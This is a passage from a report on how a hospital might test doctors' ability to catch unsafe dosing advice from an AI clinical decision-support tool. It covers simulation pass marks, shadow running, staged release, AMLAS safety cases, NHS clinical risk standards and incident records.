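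Some of the plausible errors should concern vasopressors. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussing a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine steps but more receptive to it for complex decisions, such as choosing a vasopressor. Five people are too few to generalise from, but if other doctors also welcome AI advice on hard decisions, they may check it less.

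### What Imperial's rates would mean on this unit

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 recommendations are unsafe. The middle column of this table uses the rates from the Imperial simulation. The last column uses the lower rates, calculated earlier, that the same doctors might have where errors are rare.

| | Imperial's rates | If doctors stop less |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rate | 83% | 45% |
| False-stop rate | 29% | 5% |
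| Unsafe recommendations let through, out of 100 | 17 | 55 |
| Safe recommendations stopped, out of 9,900 | 2,871 | 495 |
| Share of all stops that are of unsafe advice | 3% | 8% |

At Imperial's rates, 17 unsafe recommendations would get through, or between 9 and 25 across the 95% interval for the stop rate. Doctors would also stop about 17 safe recommendations a day. Only about one in 36 of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe, and doctors who found their objections were nearly always unnecessary would probably start to object less.

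These projections show what would happen if the assumed rates held, but there is little reason to expect those rates here. The 1% is invented, and the Imperial rates come from glaring errors that made up a third of the advice. The range of 9 to 25 reflects only the limited size of the Imperial sample, and the 55 in the last column lies far outside that range. An unsafe recommendation that gets past the doctor may still do no harm, for instance if the nurse questions it.

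### How many trials does a pass mark need?

The medical director signs the pass marks before the test so nobody can lower them after seeing the results. Each doctor reviews 20 recommendations, including one with an obvious error and one with a plausible error.

| Recommendations | Pass mark | What a pass supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 61 obvious errors | No misses | A stop rate above 95% |
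| 61 plausible errors | At most two misses | A stop rate above 90% |
| 1,098 safe recommendations | At most 10% stopped | A false-stop rate below about 13% |

The numbers of trials with unsafe recommendations come from the calculation used for Utah's clean renewals. If doctors stopped only 90% of unsafe recommendations, the chance of no misses in 29 independent trials would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. So 29 trials without a miss support a stop rate above 90% with 95% confidence. To support a stop rate above 95% with the same confidence, the hospital needs 59 trials without a miss, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%.

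A test with no room for a miss often fails good doctors. Allowing two misses in 61 trials supports the same 90% claim and treats them more fairly:

| True stop rate | Chance of passing: 29 trials, no misses | Chance of passing: 61 trials, at most two misses |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% | 41% |
| 98% | 56% | 88% |

After a failure, the hospital should change something, then test again with new cases. It must not simply repeat the test until it passes, because with a true stop rate of 90%, it would have a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

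These calculations assume the trials are independent, but repeated trials by one doctor are not, because that doctor brings the same knowledge and habits to each. Suppose one doctor in five never checks the recorded weight and misses every error that depends on it, while the others catch them all. The true stop rate is 80%. If the hospital tests five doctors six times each, there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that it happens to pick five careful ones and sees no misses in 30 trials. With 30 doctors tested once each, the chance is about 0.1%.

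That is why each doctor contributes only one trial to each of the first two pass marks. For the safe recommendations, each doctor contributes 18, and the hospital can correct for this:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number per doctor, and r is the correlation between trials by the same doctor. If r is 0.2, the 1,098 safe recommendations give only as much precision as about 250 independent ones, and the margin of error around a 10% false-stop rate doubles from about 2 percentage points to about 4.

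Spreading the errors across four hazards also leaves less evidence about each one. About 15 doctors face each kind of plausible error, and even if none of them misses it, the result supports only a claim that the stop rate for that hazard is at least about 82%. A pass therefore applies only to this mixture of errors, and the hospital should investigate any hazard that accounts for both permitted misses.

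In this test, 10% of recommendations are unsafe, still far more than the assumed 1%. At 5.4 minutes per recommendation, the average at Imperial, the test takes about 110 hours of doctors' time. Lowering the share to 1% while keeping 122 unsafe recommendations would take about 1,100 hours.

Doctors like those at Imperial would almost certainly fail. The hospital could first add a fixed rule that blocks, for example, the maximum noradrenaline dose when blood pressure is high, and let a consultant override it. Retraining the AI might achieve much less. When Festor and colleagues penalised hazardous actions during training, the AI Clinician still recommended them at 18,929 of 984,269 decision points, only 6% fewer than before. But a fixed rule can't catch a misplaced sensor, so the unit would still depend on its doctors to catch the plausible errors.

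### Running the simulation and reviewing it

The test takes place in a spare bay with a mannequin, the unit's usual pumps and one of its own nurses. A second simulated patient also needs attention, as on a normal shift. Doctors know that it is a test but not how many errors to expect. Researchers at Imperial asked doctors whether they would stop a dose, but nobody asks that here. A trial counts as a stop only if the unsafe dose never reaches the pump.

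Two intensive-care clinicians from another hospital then review the recordings without knowing how the outside panel labelled each recommendation or whether the unit is close to failing. For each unsafe dose that got through, they decide whether the doctor missed the problem, noticed it but accepted the dose, or tried too late to stop it.

The reviewers also examine the false stops, because a doctor may have had a good reason that the panel overlooked. Since relabelling could turn a failure into a pass, the hospital corrects a label only if both reviewers independently ask for it, and it publishes the result both with and without the correction.

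### Shadow running

The hospital runs the software in shadow mode on the unit's own patients to replace the assumed 1% rate of unsafe advice with a measured one. Two outside clinicians would need to judge about 2,400 recommendations to estimate a rate near 1% to within 0.4 percentage points. The software produces that many in 40 days, but consecutive recommendations for one patient often share the same fault, so the hospital runs it for 80 days and reviews every other recommendation.

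The reviewers look at past recommendations, but they must tell the unit at once if they find a patient still in danger. Any new kind of error goes into the list of hazards and becomes a seeded error in another simulation.

Shadow running can't show what would happen if doctors followed the software's recommendations. If the software recommends more fluid at noon and the doctor gives less, its four o'clock recommendation is based on the patient's condition after the doctor's treatment. Small errors that build on one another would appear only once doctors started to follow the advice.

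### Release in stages, and when to test again

In the first stage, the unit uses the software for four patients. This gives 24 recommendations a day, or about 500 in three weeks. A second doctor checks each accepted recommendation before the next is due. If 1% of recommendations are unsafe, there will be about five unsafe ones in this stage, far too few to confirm the stop rate. This stage is mainly for finding practical faults, such as recommendations that arrive during a shift handover.

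The second stage covers all ten patients, and the second doctor checks one in five accepted recommendations. In the third stage, an outside clinician audits 200 accepted recommendations a month. The medical director approves each move to the next stage. Unlike in Utah, a doctor still approves every recommendation before it takes effect.

Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to plan how to pause a tool and work without it. The unit practises this by treating patients without the software for one shift a month. It also decides in advance what will require a new test.

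| Event | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Simulation and shadow running |
| The vendor changes the screen | Simulation |
| The unit admits a new group, such as patients with brain injuries | Hazard list, simulation and shadow running for that group |
| Each nurse or doctor has more patients | Simulation at the new staffing level |
| Half of the doctors have changed | Simulation with the new doctors |
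| An unsafe recommendation harms a patient | Use pauses, and the hospital simulates the same error |
| The audit finds three unsafe doses among the last 1,000 accepted | Use pauses, and the hospital repeats the simulation |
| Twelve months have passed | Simulation |

The limit of three separates good oversight from poor fairly well. If 1% of the advice is unsafe and doctors perform at the pass marks, a 90% stop rate and a 10% false-stop rate, about one in 1,000 accepted recommendations will be unsafe. If their stop rate is 45% and their false-stop rate is 5%, about six in 1,000 will be. The audit would reach the limit about 93% of the time in the second case, compared with about 10% in the first.

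### From test results to a safety case

A safety case divides the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the University of York's method for doing this with machine learning. It has six stages:

1. define the AI's role and the safety requirements it must meet;
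2. turn those into measurable requirements for the model;
3. collect and check the data;
4. train the model;
5. verify it against the requirements;
6. deploy it and test it within the wider system.

The manufacturer would do most of this work, but the hospital's results matter in the first and last stages. In the first stage, under AMLAS, the manufacturer considers human oversight and over-reliance when deciding how safe the AI itself must be. Suppose the hospital accepts at most 10 unsafe doses getting past doctors per 10,000 recommendations. The software can then make up to 100 unsafe recommendations if doctors stop 90% of them, but only 18 if they stop 45%. Overestimating the stop rate would therefore lead the manufacturer to aim for too low a standard.

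In the last stage, the hospital provides its simulation and shadow-running results. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that a simulation represents real use well enough, so the hospital compares the time doctors spend on each recommendation in the simulation with the time they spend on the ward.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that the safety requirements given to it are correct, so the safety case for the whole system has to justify them. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, although parts of it are expected to help with reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Clinician. Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to that system in 2022 but left testing in use for later. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician demonstrator project report* covers a simulation experiment from the same line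 of work.

Two NHS standards cover clinical risk management, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that use them. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The manufacturer's AMLAS argument would support its safety case under DCB0129, and the hospital's tests would support one under DCB0160. A clinical safety officer is responsible for the process, which may include hazard workshops, a hazard log and a safety case report, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains.

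A hospital planning tests now should expect the requirements of the digital clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, to change. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, a weaker duty than having to comply. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow stronger duties, including for IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to use them. Its focus groups also identified the governance of AI as a critical gap in both standards. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

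One claim in the invented hospital's safety case might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Doctors on this unit stop more than 90% of plausible unsafe recommendations before they take effect |
| Evidence | 61 doctors each faced one such error, and two missed it. Five outside doctors had agreed on the labels, and two others reviewed the recordings |
| Weakest assumption | Doctors will stop as large a share when 1% of the advice is unsafe as they did when 10% was |
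| If the assumption is wrong | At a stop rate of 45%, 55 of every 100 unsafe recommendations would get through, instead of fewer than 10 |
| Continuing check | The monthly audit of accepted recommendations |

With the weakest assumption written down, the medical director knows what she is accepting when she approves the release. If she finds the assumption too doubtful, she can require the longer simulation or keep the second doctor's checks.

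### A record that an inquiry can use

Suppose the software uses an old weight of 110 kg for a patient who weighs 70 kg. It recommends 0.2 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, but the pump delivers 0.31 for the patient's actual weight, and the patient has a stroke. To decide who is accountable, an inquiry must establish what each party knew and did at the time.

| Party | What it knew | What it did |
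|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Known faults, test results and complaints, with dates | Versions released and warnings sent |
| Hospital | Its own test results, earlier incidents and who opened the manufacturer's warnings | Who approved the release, what training staff had and how many were on shift |
| Doctor | Exactly what the screen showed, and for how long it was open | Accepted, edited, rejected or escalated the recommendation, when and why |
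| Senior on call | What the doctor told them | When they replied and what they advised |
| Nurse | The doctor's order and the pump's alarms | Changes to the pump and any questions raised |

The hospital must also save the software version and its input data, since an updated version might give a different answer. The record might show that the patient's weight was on a second screen, that the doctor accepted the dose after nine seconds, and that the hospital had read a warning about old weights in March but told nobody on the unit. The doctor would still have to explain accepting the dose so quickly, but the hospital would bear more of the responsibility. A court would decide liability separately.

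Nine seconds of viewing doesn't show what the doctor understood, and a reason typed afterwards may justify the decision without explaining what led to it. The form can also influence the decision, because accepting advice is quicker if doctors have to give a reason only when they reject it. The hospital therefore asks for a one-tap reason in both cases. To test the record, it gives an outsider the file on a seeded error that a doctor missed, asks them to reconstruct what happened, and compares their account with the video.

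The decision record should be part of the hospital's ordinary incident reporting. Joyce and colleagues describe how Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, added an AI flag to its standard safety report. When someone uses the flag, a clinical reviewer from the AI governance team and the tool's clinical and model owners join the investigation. Duke also records near misses and cases where staff limited the harm. In the invented hospital, ticking the flag automatically attaches the decision record, so nurses don't have to reconstruct what the screen showed.

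Every unsafe recommendation that a doctor stops is a near miss, but doctors may not report something they dealt with in seconds. At Imperial's rates, doctors on the unit would stop about 18 recommendations a day, and roughly every other day one of those recommendations would be unsafe. A pharmacist therefore reviews the day's stopped recommendations and reports the unsafe ones. The clinical safety officer updates the hazard log, informs the manufacturer and reports faults to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme. The error then becomes a scenario in the next simulation.
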